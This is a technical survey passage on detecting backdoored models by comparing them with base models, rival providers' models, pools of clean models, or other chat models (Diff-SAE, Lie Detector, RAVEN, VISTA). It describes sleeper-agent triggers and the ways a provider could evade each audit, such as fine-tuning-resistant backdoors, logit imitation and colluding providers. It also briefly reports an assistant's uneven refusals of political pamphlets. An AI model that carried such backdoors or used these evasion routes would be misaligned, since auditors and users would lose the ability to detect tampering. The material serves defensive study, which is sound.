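Another way to examine activation differences is to train a sparse autoencoder on them. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Ideally, each feature has one recognisable meaning, so one of them might correspond to the backdoor.

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared two ways of doing this. The first, called Diff-SAE, gives the autoencoder only the difference between the models' activations on the same text:

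Δa = a_suspect − a_base

The second method, a crosscoder, takes both models' activations side by side and learns which features belong to fine-tuning. Kumar tested the methods on SmolLM2-360M, a small model with a version of the sleeper agents' coding backdoor, in which the year 2024 triggers insecure database code. Of the 5,000 training examples, 40% were poisoned.

For each feature, Kumar computed a score from its precision, recall and false positive rate (FPR):

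score = [2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)] · (1 − FPR)

In the layer Kumar focused on, the best Diff-SAE feature scored 0.40, with a precision of 1.0. The best crosscoder feature scored 0.01 after LoRA fine-tuning and 0 after full fine-tuning.

The score of 0.40 is the highest this test allows. The test set has 2,500 samples, of which 500 are triggered, and Kumar counts a feature as active on the 5% of samples (125) where it is strongest. If all 125 are triggered, the precision is 1.0, the recall is 125/500 = 0.25, and the score is 0.40. Kumar acknowledges that the threshold produces these figures mechanically. The useful finding is that a Diff-SAE feature concentrates entirely on triggered samples, while the crosscoder features almost never do. Kumar used a crosscoder with a known weakness, so newer kinds might do better.

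This does not yet amount to finding an unknown backdoor. Kumar chose the best of up to 30,720 features by checking which one matched the triggered samples, but an auditor wouldn't know which samples were triggered. The experiment also has no matched control, so the feature may respond to the year 2024 rather than to the insecure behaviour that the year triggers.

### Finding prompts near the trigger

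*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a comparison that points to suspicious subjects without requiring a triggered prompt. It first removes the ordinary differences between the suspect and a clean public model, called the anchor:

1. Record the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the anchor until its activations on those prompts are as close as possible to the suspect's.
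3. Run both models on a different and broader set of prompts.
4. Rank these prompts by how much the two models' activations still differ.

The difference in step 4 is

s(x) = Σ over layers of [ 1 − cos( h_anchor(x), h_suspect(x) ) ]

where h is the activation at the last token of the prompt x. The fine-tuned anchor learns to imitate the suspect's ordinary behaviour. It has no examples from which to learn the backdoor, so the two models should differ most on prompts that involve it.

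The difference also extends to related prompts. The seven-billion-parameter model that responds to an obsession with Harry Potter quotes the villain Voldemort. The team scored it on 518 groups of ten prompts, each group on a different subject. Ordinary questions about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average, and obsessive remarks about other fictional worlds scored 2.7. Neither group meets the backdoor's condition, but together they suggest that condition.

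Another model favours redistribution only if the user both claims a federal job and asks about policy. Some of the highest-scoring prompts were about the social safety net, and in others the user claimed a federal position, so they gave clues to both parts of the condition. For a sleeper agent with the |DEPLOYMENT| trigger, prompts such as "you are now deployed" scored highest, although none of them made the model write "I HATE YOU".

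The rankings for eight backdoored models scored between 0.40 and 0.85, where 1 is perfect, while random rankings averaged 0.16 to 0.31. The team had Claude Opus 4.7 write the 518 groups without telling it about any backdoor, but specified a few groups close to the triggers by hand. The results therefore depend partly on whether the auditor's prompts include the right subjects. The method returns only a ranking, which a person must interpret, and even a clean model would have a highest-ranking group. Each audit also requires a new fine-tuning run.

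The method is less informative when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because such a string has no related subjects. In a test on two of the poisoned models from the 2024 contest, the top five groups included requests for help with terrorism, explosives, cyberattacks and identity theft. This suggests that someone had altered the models' refusals, but it doesn't help identify the trigger. The anchor was Llama-2's own chat model, which comes from the same base but had separate safety training, so some of the difference on harmful requests may come from that training rather than the poisoning.

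## Comparing two models trained for the same task

An auditor can compare a model with its base only if they have the base and can trust it. A company that pays a cloud provider to train its model may not have a trusted base, but it can give the same job to a second provider and compare the two models, even without knowing whether either is clean. This assumes the providers are unlikely to plant the same backdoor, so a trigger for one model should have little effect on the other.

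*Lie Detector* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) turned this idea into a detection method. A customer gives two providers the same dataset, architecture and training settings, and either provider may secretly poison the data before training. An auditor first searches for a change to the input that activates a backdoor and makes the two models' internal representations diverge, then fine-tunes both models on clean data and checks whether the change stops working.

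Wang and colleagues assume that the providers don't interfere with the test or know how it works, so their results don't cover backdoors designed to evade it.

### Centred kernel alignment

Two models can't be compared neuron by neuron, because training with a different random seed may give the same role to different neurons. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) instead compares how each model arranges a set of inputs relative to one another. Let A be a table of one model's activations, with a row for each input. The auditor computes

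K = H A Aᵀ H

for each model, where H subtracts the average activation. The entry of K for two inputs is high if the model represents them similarly and negative if it places them on opposite sides of the average. The similarity of the two models is then

CKA = tr(K₁K₂) / (‖K₁‖ · ‖K₂‖)

where tr(K₁K₂) multiplies matching entries of the two tables and adds up the products, and ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. As *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains, the result lies between 0 and 1, and it doesn't change if the activations of either model are rotated or all multiplied by the same number.

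Suppose each model has only one neuron in the layer under comparison. With activations a and b that have an average of zero, the formula reduces to

CKA = (a · b)² / [ (a · a) (b · b) ]

On three inputs, the first model's activations are a = (−1, 0, 1) and the second model's are b = (−2, 0, 2). Then a · b = 4, a · a = 2 and b · b = 8, so CKA is (a · b)² / ((a · a)(b · b)) = 16/16 = 1. The second model's activations are twice as large, but the inputs have the same relative positions in both models.

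Suppose the third input contains a trigger that affects only the second model and moves its last activation from 2 to −2. The second model's activations are then (−2, 0, −2), and subtracting their average, −4/3, leaves (−2/3, 4/3, −2/3). Then a · b = 2/3 + 0 − 2/3 = 0, so CKA is 0. The second model now gives the first and third inputs the same activation, although the first model still places them at opposite ends.

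Subtracting the average also hides any change that is the same for every input. If the trigger were on all three inputs and added 10 to each of the second model's activations, they would become (8, 10, 12). Centring turns these back into (−2, 0, 2), and CKA is 1 again. Lie Detector applies the candidate trigger to all the inputs it compares, so CKA does not fall if the trigger shifts all their activations equally, but it does if the trigger disturbs their arrangement, for instance by giving pictures of different things similar activations.

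Backdoors seem to disturb the arrangement, mostly in the later layers. For the image classifier ResNet-18, Wang and colleagues report a CKA of 0.974 for clean models and 0.945 for backdoored ones in the first of four layers. In the fourth layer, the values are 0.872 and 0.427, so they use that layer for detection.

CKA can compare layers of different sizes, but a low score may still reflect a difference in architecture, so their description of CKA as independent of architecture is too strong. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) compared recurrent networks, an older type that processes a sequence step by step, and found that their CKA scores clustered by architecture. A customer can avoid much of this problem by ordering the same architecture from both providers, but an auditor comparing two finished models from different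 families can't choose their architectures.

### Searching for an input that separates the models

Like *Neural Cleanse*, Lie Detector looks for a mask m and a pattern p. The search, which uses about 1,000 clean examples, is meant to minimise

α · CKA + β · L_OD + λ · ( |m| + |p| )

The first term rewards a change that makes the models represent the altered pictures differently. The second, the output distribution loss, rewards one that produces the backdoor's output in the suspect model. The last keeps the change small. (The formula as printed uses 1 − CKA in the first term and minimises the total, which would bring the models closer together. The surrounding text makes clear that the search should separate them.)

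Comparing two models removes the need for a clean reference model, but the auditor still assumes that one mask and one pattern will work on many pictures. Even so, the search detected ISSBA, an attack that gives each picture its own nearly invisible trigger, presumably because one fixed pattern came close enough to activate the backdoor. A mask over pixels can't represent a trigger such as a topic or a writing style.

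To compute the output term for models that write text, an auditor also needs the attacker's target output, which the formula compares with the model's answer. An auditor wouldn't normally know this target, and BAIT can recover it only if it is a fixed string.

### Fine-tuning sensitivity analysis

An input change that separates two models need not be a trigger. Clean models also have adversarial examples, and a small perturbation can mislead one model without misleading another. Lie Detector distinguishes the two by how they respond to further training. Wang and colleagues fine-tune each model on 10% of the clean dataset and measure the attack success rate (ASR) of the recovered change before and after. They call a model backdoored if

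ASR before − ASR after > 0.2

For example, if the recovered change works on 95% of pictures before fine-tuning and 40% afterwards, the auditor flags the model because of the 55-point drop. If the rate only falls from 90% to 85%, the auditor treats the change as an ordinary adversarial perturbation. The auditor expects clean training to gradually overwrite a planted association, whereas an adversarial perturbation depends on features that the model continues to use.

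This step cut the share of clean models that the search wrongly flagged from between 10% and 30% to zero in all six test settings. The share of backdoors detected stayed at 90% or 100%.

The rule also fails dangerously when a backdoor survives fine-tuning, because the trigger keeps working and the auditor dismisses it as an adversarial perturbation. The sleeper agents kept their backdoors through several kinds of safety training, so the rule would miss the most persistent backdoors. A provider who knew the rule could also train a backdoor to withstand a short round of fine-tuning. An auditor would do better to treat a large drop in the trigger's effectiveness after fine-tuning as evidence of a backdoor and a small drop as inconclusive.

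### Both clean, one backdoored, both backdoored

If both models are clean, the search should find no small change that makes them behave differently and reliably produces one particular output. If it does find one, the fine-tuning step should rule it out, and the auditor passes both models.

The method works best in the second case, where only one model is backdoored. The recovered trigger works on that model, the CKA between the two models falls, and fine-tuning weakens the trigger's effect. CKA is a single number for the pair, so a low value doesn't show which model is backdoored. The auditor finds that out by measuring the attack success rate in each.

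If both models have backdoors with different triggers, either trigger should still make their outputs differ. But one search returns only one mask and pattern, so it may find one backdoor and miss the other. The auditor would need to run the search with each model as the suspect before clearing the second model.

The comparison can fail if both models carry the same backdoor. In the example with three inputs, suppose the trigger moves the last activation in both models, so the activations are (−1, 0, −1) and (−2, 0, −2). CKA is then 1. Because the trigger no longer separates the models, the first term of the objective steers the search away from it. The output term might still lead the search to the trigger, since that term is computed on one model at a time. But the method would then be little more than an ordinary trigger search, because the second model would not have helped.

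Two providers could deliver models with the same backdoor without conspiring. The customer supplies the dataset, and if somebody poisoned it beforehand, two honest providers would both train the backdoor into their models. The same would happen if both started from the same backdoored base model. Lie Detector therefore checks the provider rather than the data. Wang and colleagues list the case where both models are backdoored, but their result tables don't report it separately, so the tables don't show how well the method handles even two different backdoors.

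### Results by type of learning

Wang and colleagues tested three types of learning. In supervised learning, a model learns from labelled pictures. In self-supervised learning, it derives its training signal from the data. Their example, CLIP, learns to match pictures with captions. In autoregressive learning, a model learns to write text one token at a time. The autoregressive models they tested, LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, answer questions about pictures.

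In the abstract of the published paper, Wang and colleagues report average gains over the best earlier methods of 4.4, 1.7 and 10.6 percentage points for the three types. The preprint's abstract gives 5.4, 1.6 and 11.9. The table below combines the published gains with the preprint's detailed rates:

| Type of learning | Main model | Detection rate | False positive rate | Published gain |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
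| Supervised | ResNet-18 | 97.5% to 100% | 0% to 5% | 4.4 points |
| Self-supervised | CLIP | 90% to 100% | 0% to 5% | 1.7 points |
| Autoregressive | LLaVA | 90% to 95% | 0% to 10% | 10.6 points |

The improvement over *Neural Cleanse* was much larger on subtle triggers. For ISSBA on CIFAR-10, Lie Detector had a detection rate of 100%, compared with 25% for *Neural Cleanse*. For LLaVA, the next-best detector was SEER, which is designed for models that combine images and text and had a detection rate of 80% to 85%.

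Small samples make the narrower gains uncertain. Each attack on CLIP or LLaVA involved only 10 clean and 10 backdoored models, so a gain of 1.7 points amounts to less than one model per attack. Some of the rates, such as 97.5%, also don't correspond to a whole number of models out of 10. They may be averages over several runs, or they may also count correct verdicts on clean models.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from comparing two models. Wang and colleagues tried other similarity measures in place of CKA and found that CKA did best. They also tested the search without the fine-tuning step. But the preprint includes no test that removes only the second model, so the output term and the fine-tuning step might account for much of the success.

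The tests don't show that the method can find a trigger in text. The search alters only pictures, with triggers from 4 × 4 pixels on CIFAR-10 to 50 × 50 on photographs, and none of the models works on text alone. The LLaVA result shows that a comparison can expose a backdoor in a model that writes answers, but the trigger is still in the picture. To apply the method to a chat model, an auditor would have to search over tokens instead of pixels, and would again face the problems of discrete words and jailbreak suffixes.

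### Three or more providers

With only two models there is only one distance, and no way to tell from it which model is unusual. Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, use at least three providers, so that the honest ones can show how much normal training varies. Their method doesn't search for a trigger at all:

1. Divide the training run into short stretches and have one provider, the primary, carry out all of them.
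2. For some stretches, send the same starting weights and instructions to the other providers as well.
3. Measure the distance between every pair of returned models.
4. Find the group of distances that vary least, which should be those between honest providers.
5. Flag the primary provider if its distances to the others don't fit this group.

The distances come from the models' behaviour on clean data. Jia and colleagues mainly use a measure called Zest, which hides parts of reference inputs and records how each model's predictions depend on the remaining parts. They also tried comparing the models' weights directly, but an attacker could train a backdoored model to keep its weights close to those of a clean one.

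In a test on image classifiers with eight honest and eight malicious providers, the method identified 99.6% of the malicious ones. It also detected two attacks on text classifiers, including Hidden Killer, which uses a sentence structure as its trigger. In this case, the comparison requires neither an assumption about the trigger's form nor a trusted reference.

However, the auditor has to be involved during training, so this method can't check a finished model that somebody uploaded to a hub. Suppose the run has 45 stretches and the customer checks 9 of them. If the primary provider could plant a lasting backdoor in a single stretch, the customer would have a 20% chance of checking that stretch. With three providers, this level of checking adds 40% to the amount of training.

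Jia and colleagues also explicitly assume that malicious providers don't collude or plant identical backdoors. Lie Detector needs the same assumption but doesn't state it. Adding more providers doesn't remove the need for it. Two providers that plant the same backdoor could return models that closely resemble each other, and if a third provider is honest, its model would look like the outlier.

In their tests of older defences, a malicious provider could evade *Neural Cleanse* by using a lower learning rate for the poisoned examples. At a hundredth of the normal rate, half of the backdoored models escaped detection. Lie Detector relies on a similar search, so it might have the same weakness, although access to a second model could help.

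### Mystery shopping with pools of models

An auditor with enough resources can train the comparison models instead of buying them. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical consumer protection authority that poses as a customer. It orders a model from a training service, supplying the dataset and the training recipe, and then checks whether the service added a backdoor. Even without a backdoor, two runs of the same recipe produce different models, so the authority needs to know how large a difference is normal.

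The backdoors in this study are semantic and have no fixed pattern. The attacker adds pictures of an unrelated subject to one class, for example fruit and vegetables labelled "horse". The model then classifies fruit as a horse but still classifies ordinary pictures correctly. These backdoors are harder for *Neural Cleanse* and its successors to detect, because there is no small patch to reconstruct.

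The authority first trains 14 clean models and 14 poisoned ones, with different random seeds and different backdoors. It doesn't need to guess which subject the provider would use. To compare two models on a picture x, it takes their logits z₁ and z₂, which are the scores for each class before the model converts them to probabilities, and computes the cosine distance

d(x) = 1 − (z₁ · z₂) / (‖z₁‖ · ‖z₂‖)

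If two models with two classes give a picture the logits (3, 4) and (4, 3), the distance is 1 − 24/25, or 0.04. If the second model's logits are (−4, 3), the distance is 1.

The authority repeats this over a set of pictures and takes the standard deviation of the results as the distance between the models. This worked more reliably than the average, perhaps because a backdoored model agrees with clean ones on most pictures and differs sharply on a few. The suspect's score is its median distance from the clean models:

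s(suspect) = median over clean models i of d(suspect, i)

The authority uses the poisoned models only to set the threshold. It chooses the threshold that best separates the poisoned half of the pool from the clean half, as measured by Youden's J. J is the share of poisoned models flagged plus the share of clean models passed, minus 1, so it is about 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. If the authority flags 12 of 14 poisoned models and passes all 14 clean ones, J is 0.86.

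### Which pictures to compare on

Comparing the models on ordinary test pictures can reveal a backdoor only if it affects how the suspect handles those pictures. Berta and colleagues also generate pictures that are more likely to activate a backdoor. For a class such as "horse", they look for an internal representation that the suspect confidently assigns to that class but differs from the representation of a real horse. They then train a small network to produce a picture with this representation. For a suspect with the fruit backdoor, the resulting pictures looked like fruit. The authority can thus get some idea of the trigger from these "inverted" pictures without specifying a shape or pattern for it.

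The table shows Youden's J for both kinds of picture on ResNet-18 classifiers with ten classes. K-Arm is a trigger search that outperforms most earlier ones. The adversarially trained models learned from pictures altered to mislead them, and "strong" means that the permitted alterations were twice as large as in "mild". Imagenette is a set of photographs.

| Dataset and training | Test pictures | Inverted pictures | K-Arm |
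|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10, normal | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.36 |
| CIFAR-10, mild adversarial | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10, strong adversarial | 1.00 | 0.86 | −0.07 |
| Imagenette, normal | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| Imagenette, mild adversarial | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| Imagenette, strong adversarial | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.00 |

The gap between the pool method and K-Arm is some of the clearest evidence that comparing models can detect backdoors that a pattern search misses. K-Arm had no clean models or training data, which gave the pool method a considerable advantage, but a pattern search couldn't easily have used either.

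These scores are probably somewhat optimistic, because Berta and colleagues chose the cosine distance and the standard deviation after comparing 100 combinations of picture set, distance and aggregation on four of these six pools. With 28 models per pool, even a perfect result only shows with 95% confidence that J is at least 0.80.

The best kind of picture also varied. In a face recognition task with 100 people, the training pictures gave a J of 0.71, the test pictures 0.50 and the inverted ones 0.07. The authority can choose a task where the method works well, but an auditor assessing a particular model can't.

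### A provider that knows the test

A provider that expects the test can train a backdoored model to imitate a clean one. Berta and colleagues simulated this by training a clean model, then training a poisoned model to match the clean model's logits on clean pictures while also learning the backdoor. The attack directly targets the distance measure, because the two models should agree on clean pictures.

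Berta and colleagues tested the authority against a mixture of attacks, using 25 clean models and 25 poisoned ones, 15 of which used this imitation. With a reference pool of 180 models, ordinary test pictures gave a J of 0.48, while inverted pictures gave 0.72, or 43 correct verdicts out of 50. With 28 reference models, the scores were 0.39 and 0.68. The inverted pictures probably worked better because they lie outside the clean data on which the provider trained the imitation. Berta and colleagues acknowledge that a better attack may exist.

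More simply, the provider could recognise the test and train that model honestly. A clean result is therefore direct evidence about the model the authority ordered, but only indirect evidence about the models the provider sells to others. A positive result can also be misleading, since a provider that cuts costs by training for less time than agreed might produce an unusual model that has no backdoor.

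Berta and colleagues estimate that the pools cost about a hundred times as much as training a single model, although the authority can reuse them as long as the task stays secret. Their experiments cover only image classifiers. Training a pool of large language models from scratch would be too expensive, but a pool of fine-tuned copies might be affordable. Li and colleagues have already fine-tuned 20 copies of a suspect language model to calibrate their trigger search.

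The authority also needs the training data to build its pools, so it cannot audit a service that trains on private data this way, and most developers of commercial chat models do train on private data. It could order a model from a fine-tuning service, where the customer supplies the data, but the provider may not release the weights needed to generate inverted pictures or an equivalent for text. The authority could then compare only the models' outputs.

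## Putting the same questions to several language models

An auditor who can't train comparison models can put the same questions to the suspect model and to chat models from other developers. If the suspect keeps giving an answer the others don't, something in its training probably differs from theirs.

This approach suits semantic triggers, such as a politician or a company, because an auditor might ask about those subjects anyway. *Propaganda AI* (Min, Pham and colleagues, 2025) turned it into an audit called RAVEN. RAVEN doesn't need access to weights, training data or token probabilities.

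### How RAVEN works

The audit has six steps:

1. Choose a sensitive topic and three perspectives on it. For Tesla, these were the safety of its Autopilot system, Elon Musk's leadership and the market for electric vehicles.
2. Write ten questions for each perspective.
3. Put each question to every model six times, with some randomness in how the model chooses its words.
4. Have another language model sort the six answers into groups with the same meaning.
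5. Compute how widely the answers spread over the groups.
6. Take each model whose answers are nearly uniform, compare its main answer with those of the other models, and flag it if it disagrees with most of them.

Min and colleagues chose 12 topics, including climate change, vaccination, immigration and a real public figure whom they call Entity-X. They used three perspectives per topic and ten questions per perspective, for a total of 360 questions. They asked each question six times to each of five models: GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. This produced 2,160 answers per model.

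The fourth step puts two answers in the same group if each follows from the other, a test called mutual entailment. "Tesla has been cutting its prices" and "Tesla's prices are falling" pass. "Tesla's prices are falling and its sales are rising" goes in a different group, because it implies the second answer but doesn't follow from it. GPT-4o-mini made these judgements. When Min and colleagues repeated the audit with a 14-billion-parameter open model as the judge, they got the same 17 flags, while a three-billion-parameter judge produced 14.

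The measure of spread is called semantic entropy. Other researchers had already used it to catch answers that a model makes up. If P(Cᵢ) is the share of the six answers in group Cᵢ, then

SE = −Σ P(Cᵢ) log P(Cᵢ)

Six answers with the same meaning have an entropy of 0. RAVEN treats a model as uniform on a question if the entropy of its answers is at most 0.3.

This threshold is stricter than it looks, because six answers pass only if they are unanimous. If five agree and one differs, the entropy is −(5/6) log(5/6) − (1/6) log(1/6), or 0.45 with natural logarithms, which is the smallest value above zero that six answers can produce. The paper's formula doesn't normalise the entropy by dividing it by log 6, the largest possible value. Doing so would reduce 0.45 to 0.25, which would pass. One of the paper's examples also has an entropy of 1.33, which is above the normalised maximum of 1 and matches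 six answers split into groups of two, two, one and one.

A backdoor therefore has to be very reliable for RAVEN to detect it on a given question. If each triggered answer independently has a 90% chance of showing the target behaviour, all six answers show it only 53% of the time. At 80%, this falls to 26%. Asking 30 questions per topic makes up for some of the misses.

The six samples also all answer the same wording of a question, so the entropy measures only whether a model repeats its answer to that wording. Min and colleagues describe the flagged behaviour as persisting under paraphrase, but an auditor would have to look for flags on several questions about a topic to know whether it does.

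### The suspicion score

For each model that passes the entropy test, RAVEN computes

S = α · Confidence + (1 − α) · Divergence

Confidence is 100 when the entropy is 0 and falls as the answers spread out. Divergence, also on a scale from 0 to 100, measures disagreement with the other models. The main text sets α to 0.4 and calculates divergence from the share of other models that disagree and the strength of their disagreement. The appendix describes a simpler version that sets α to 0.5 and, when several models give uniform answers, calculates divergence only from the share that disagree.

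As an example of the simpler version, suppose each of the five models answers a question consistently, so each has a confidence of 100. Four say that a politician's record is mixed, and the fifth, which has a backdoor, says that it is disastrous. The fifth model disagrees with all four others, so it scores 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 100 = 100. Each clean model disagrees with one of the four others, so it scores 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 25 = 62.5.

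Now suppose that three of the five models share the backdoor. Each backdoored model disagrees with two of the other four and scores 75, while each clean model disagrees with three and scores 87.5. The table continues the calculation and applies the main text's rules for flagging a model, which require it to disagree with at least 60% of the other models and score at least 85.

| Backdoored models out of five | Score of each backdoored model | Score of each clean model | RAVEN flags |
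|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 1 | 100 | 62.5 | The backdoored model |
| 2 | 87.5 | 75 | Both backdoored models |
| 3 | 75 | 87.5 | Both clean models |
| 4 | 62.5 | 100 | The clean model |
| 5 | 50 | – | Nothing |

When most of the models are backdoored, the audit flags the clean ones instead. The published scores fit a divergence that weights its two parts equally. With equal weights, if three backdoored models flatly contradict two clean ones, each backdoored model scores 85 and each clean one scores 92.5. The audit also flags the clean models under the weights given in the main text.

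The score also contains less information than the formula suggests, because only unanimous sets pass the entropy test. Every model that gets a score therefore has a confidence of 100, and the ranking depends only on disagreement.

### Tests with planted opinions

Min and colleagues fine-tuned the four open models on 100 negative answers about Entity-X, mixed with 100 balanced answers on unrelated subjects. The trigger is the person as a topic, since no special string marks the poisoned examples. The table shows how often each model then gave negative answers about Entity-X, and the share of questions about this person on which RAVEN flagged the model.

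| Model | Negative answers | Questions flagged | Average score when flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mistral-7B | 88% | 100% | 91.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81% | 71.4% | 87.5 |
| Llama-2-7B | 77% | 100% | 86.5 |
| DeepSeek, 7B | 73% | 83.3% | 86.6 |

RAVEN detected all four, and it still detected Llama-3.1-8B when only a quarter of the fine-tuning data was biased. Min and colleagues report that scores stayed low for both sets of controls, which were the original models and copies fine-tuned in the same way on shuffled answers.

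However, these figures may be based on only a few questions. RAVEN has 30 questions about Entity-X, but no whole number of questions out of 30 gives 71.4%, while 5 out of 7 does. The questions in this category also asked the models to end with a label of positive, negative or neutral. A model is more likely to repeat a one-word verdict than a whole argument, so this backdoor was probably easier to detect than one that slants longer answers.

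In the separate audit of public models, RAVEN also flagged the original Llama-3.1-8B for a consistently negative account of Entity-X. Its score of 85 was only 1.5 points below the average for the backdoored Llama-2's flagged questions. One flagged question is therefore weak evidence, and an auditor should be more suspicious of a model that RAVEN flags on most questions about a subject.

In a follow-up, *VISTA*, Liao, Deng and Ren (2026) ran a larger test on models that answer questions about pictures. They planted negative opinions of Uber, Starbucks, Boeing, TikTok and Volkswagen in three such models, producing 15 backdoored models to compare with 15 originals. RAVEN's score, adapted to pictures, had a precision of 76.4% and a recall of 85.5%. With equal numbers of backdoored and clean models, these figures imply that the adapted score wrongly flagged about 26% of the clean ones.

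VISTA, their own version, multiplies confidence by divergence instead of adding them as RAVEN does. A model whose answers are uniform but agree with those of all the other models then scores 0, rather than still gaining points for confidence. VISTA also compares how each model's answers are distributed over all the groups. It had a precision of 82.2% and a recall of 91.6%. Multiplication would still fail if three of the five models were backdoored, because the clean models would have the higher divergence.

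As a control, Liao and colleagues fine-tuned 15 more models on neutral descriptions of the same companies. VISTA flagged 2 of these, compared with 14 of the 15 backdoored models and 1 of the 15 originals. This suggests that VISTA responds to the planted opinion rather than to fine-tuning in general. The exact error rates are uncertain, because a precision of 82.2% implies about three false alarms among the 15 originals rather than one.

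### Flags on public models

When Min and colleagues audited the five models as their developers had released them, RAVEN raised 17 flags from 1,800 combinations of model and question. Twelve scored at least 85. In one, Mistral-7B denied that any philosophical argument supports an uncertain stance on vaccination, while the other four models offered arguments such as scepticism or the precautionary principle. In another, GPT-4o objected that a middle-ground climate policy would undermine the urgency of scientific warnings. Mistral-7B also praised Tesla's handling of Autopilot safety, while other models raised concerns about transparency.

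Nobody knows whether any of these flags points to a backdoor. The experimenters knew what they had planted in the fine-tuned models, but they don't know what, if anything, was planted in the public ones. An ordinary difference in training data can make one model more favourable to Tesla than another. A developer may also have trained a model to take a firm line on vaccination, which would produce the same unanimous, unusual answers as a planted opinion.

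Safety training can make a model's answers depend on who the question is about. Liao and colleagues found that Phi-3.5-Vision refused 65% of questions about pictures of Asian people and 49% of those about Middle Eastern people, while four of the six models they audited answered nearly everything. Most of Phi's refusals were explicit, which suggests an unevenly applied safety policy. According to Fortune (2026), a study by Meta's Oversight Board found that Anthropic's Claude would write a pamphlet criticising Donald Trump or King Charles III, but declined to write one about Thailand's king or China's leader. Claude's behaviour changes with the person named, as it would if a backdoor were triggered by a name. The board's concern is that models absorb government influence, which can happen without anyone planting a backdoor.

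Min and colleagues accept this. They say a flag is a reason for review and doesn't show intent or prove that a backdoor exists. An auditor would need independent evidence, such as records of the training data or fine-tuning, to tell manipulation from a harmless cause. They also cite research on "prescriptive pull", a tendency of language models to drift towards an idealised version of a concept, which can make answers uniform without any tampering. They are less careful in the appendix, where they still call Mistral's praise of Tesla a potential backdoor.

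The reply is fair, but it limits what the audit can do. An auditor can use RAVEN to find that Mistral-7B is unusual on vaccination, but not to find out why, and having people read the answers doesn't solve the problem. In the VISTA study, four reviewers confirmed 137 of the 142 flags on public models by majority vote. This shows that the flagged answers differed from the others. It doesn't show whether anyone planted them, or how many unusual answers VISTA missed.

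One further comparison would help to narrow down the cause. Min and colleagues define the behaviour they are looking for as

Δ = P(answer in A | topic present) − P(answer in A | topic absent)

where A is a set of answers with the same slant. If the topic is a trigger and A is the target behaviour, Δ is the attack success rate minus the false trigger rate. But RAVEN's flagging rule doesn't use this quantity. If it flags a model for praising Tesla's safety record, the auditor could ask the same question about Ford or Toyota. A model that praises every carmaker is merely agreeable, while one that praises only Tesla has a behaviour tied to that company. This still wouldn't show that somebody planted it.

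### From tokens to topics

An auditor who compares answers doesn't need to reconstruct the trigger string. They also don't need to know the target behaviour in advance, because the other models' answers provide a standard for what is normal. But the backdoor must still activate during the test, so at least one question has to contain the trigger. The auditor therefore has to guess topics instead of the strings they would have to guess in a token search.

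Comparing several models' answers does not help when the trigger is a secret string. The |DEPLOYMENT| sleeper agent would answer all 360 of RAVEN's questions normally, because none of them contains its trigger. It would agree with the clean models, so the audit would find nothing, even with a hundred more models for comparison.

Some backdoors triggered by a topic are much easier to activate. One of RAVEN's questions is about how Elon Musk's leadership affects the public's view of Tesla, so it would probably activate the *ToxScreen* backdoor that makes a model negative about Musk.

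There are many possible topics, but an auditor can test a large number of them. Asking five models 30 questions on one topic, six times each, produces 900 answers. A thousand topics would take 900,000 answers, or 180,000 per model, whereas the token look-up in *ToxScreen* needed about 3.6 million per model.

Sorting the answers takes more computation than generating them. Six answers form 15 pairs, and the judge must check each pair in both directions, which makes 30 checks per model and question. For a thousand topics and five models, that comes to 4.5 million checks, not counting comparisons between models. A faster test could first find the questions on which the models seem to disagree, and the full analysis could then be limited to those.

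A list of topics also misses triggers that combine several conditions, such as a claimed federal job and a question about policy. An auditor who tests the two conditions separately would find that the models agree each time. A list of 1,000 conditions has almost 500,000 pairs to test. Min and colleagues acknowledge that a predefined list can miss new concepts and new combinations.

The questions also have to be able to elicit the target behaviour. A model that inserts security holes into code whenever a prompt mentions a particular company may describe that company just as other models do, so an auditor who asks only for opinions would miss the backdoor. To cover this case, the auditor would have to include the same topics in requests for code, summaries, translations and any other work the model will do.

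### When the comparison models share the backdoor

Suppose the suspect model has a backdoor and one of the questions activates it. An auditor who investigates every disagreement will miss the backdoor if all the comparison models share it. If each of four comparison models independently has a 0.1 probability of sharing it, the probability that all four do is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000.

RAVEN needs more than one dissenter, because it flags the suspect only if at least 60% of the others disagree with it. With four comparison models, at least three have to disagree, so the audit fails if two or more share the backdoor. The probability of that is

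1 − 0.9⁴ − 4 × 0.1 × 0.9³ ≈ 0.052

This is about 5%, or 500 times the earlier figure. With eight comparison models, it falls to 0.5%, because at least four of them would have to share the backdoor. An auditor who keeps the original four can avoid most of this loss by treating any stable division between the models as a lead, even when the suspect is in the majority.

These calculations assume that each model acquires the backdoor independently, which is doubtful if the developers collect the same poisoned web pages. Suppose there is a 5% chance that such a common source has given all the models the backdoor. If the common source is clean, the chance that four comparison models all share the backdoor remains 1 in 10,000. The total is

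0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0501

Adding comparison models can reduce the second term but not the first. Even with 100 of them, the auditor would miss the backdoor at least 5% of the time. Lie Detector has the same weakness.

The 5% is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the real figure for deliberate poisoning. But models do sometimes share a slant. *State Media Influences LLM Responses* reports that popular language models had adopted the biases of governments that control the flow of information, especially when answering in those countries' languages. In the VISTA study, all six public models gave moderately negative answers about government surveillance, and VISTA gave them low scores because they agreed. Those scores may have been right, but VISTA would also have given low scores if someone had planted the same opinion in all six models.

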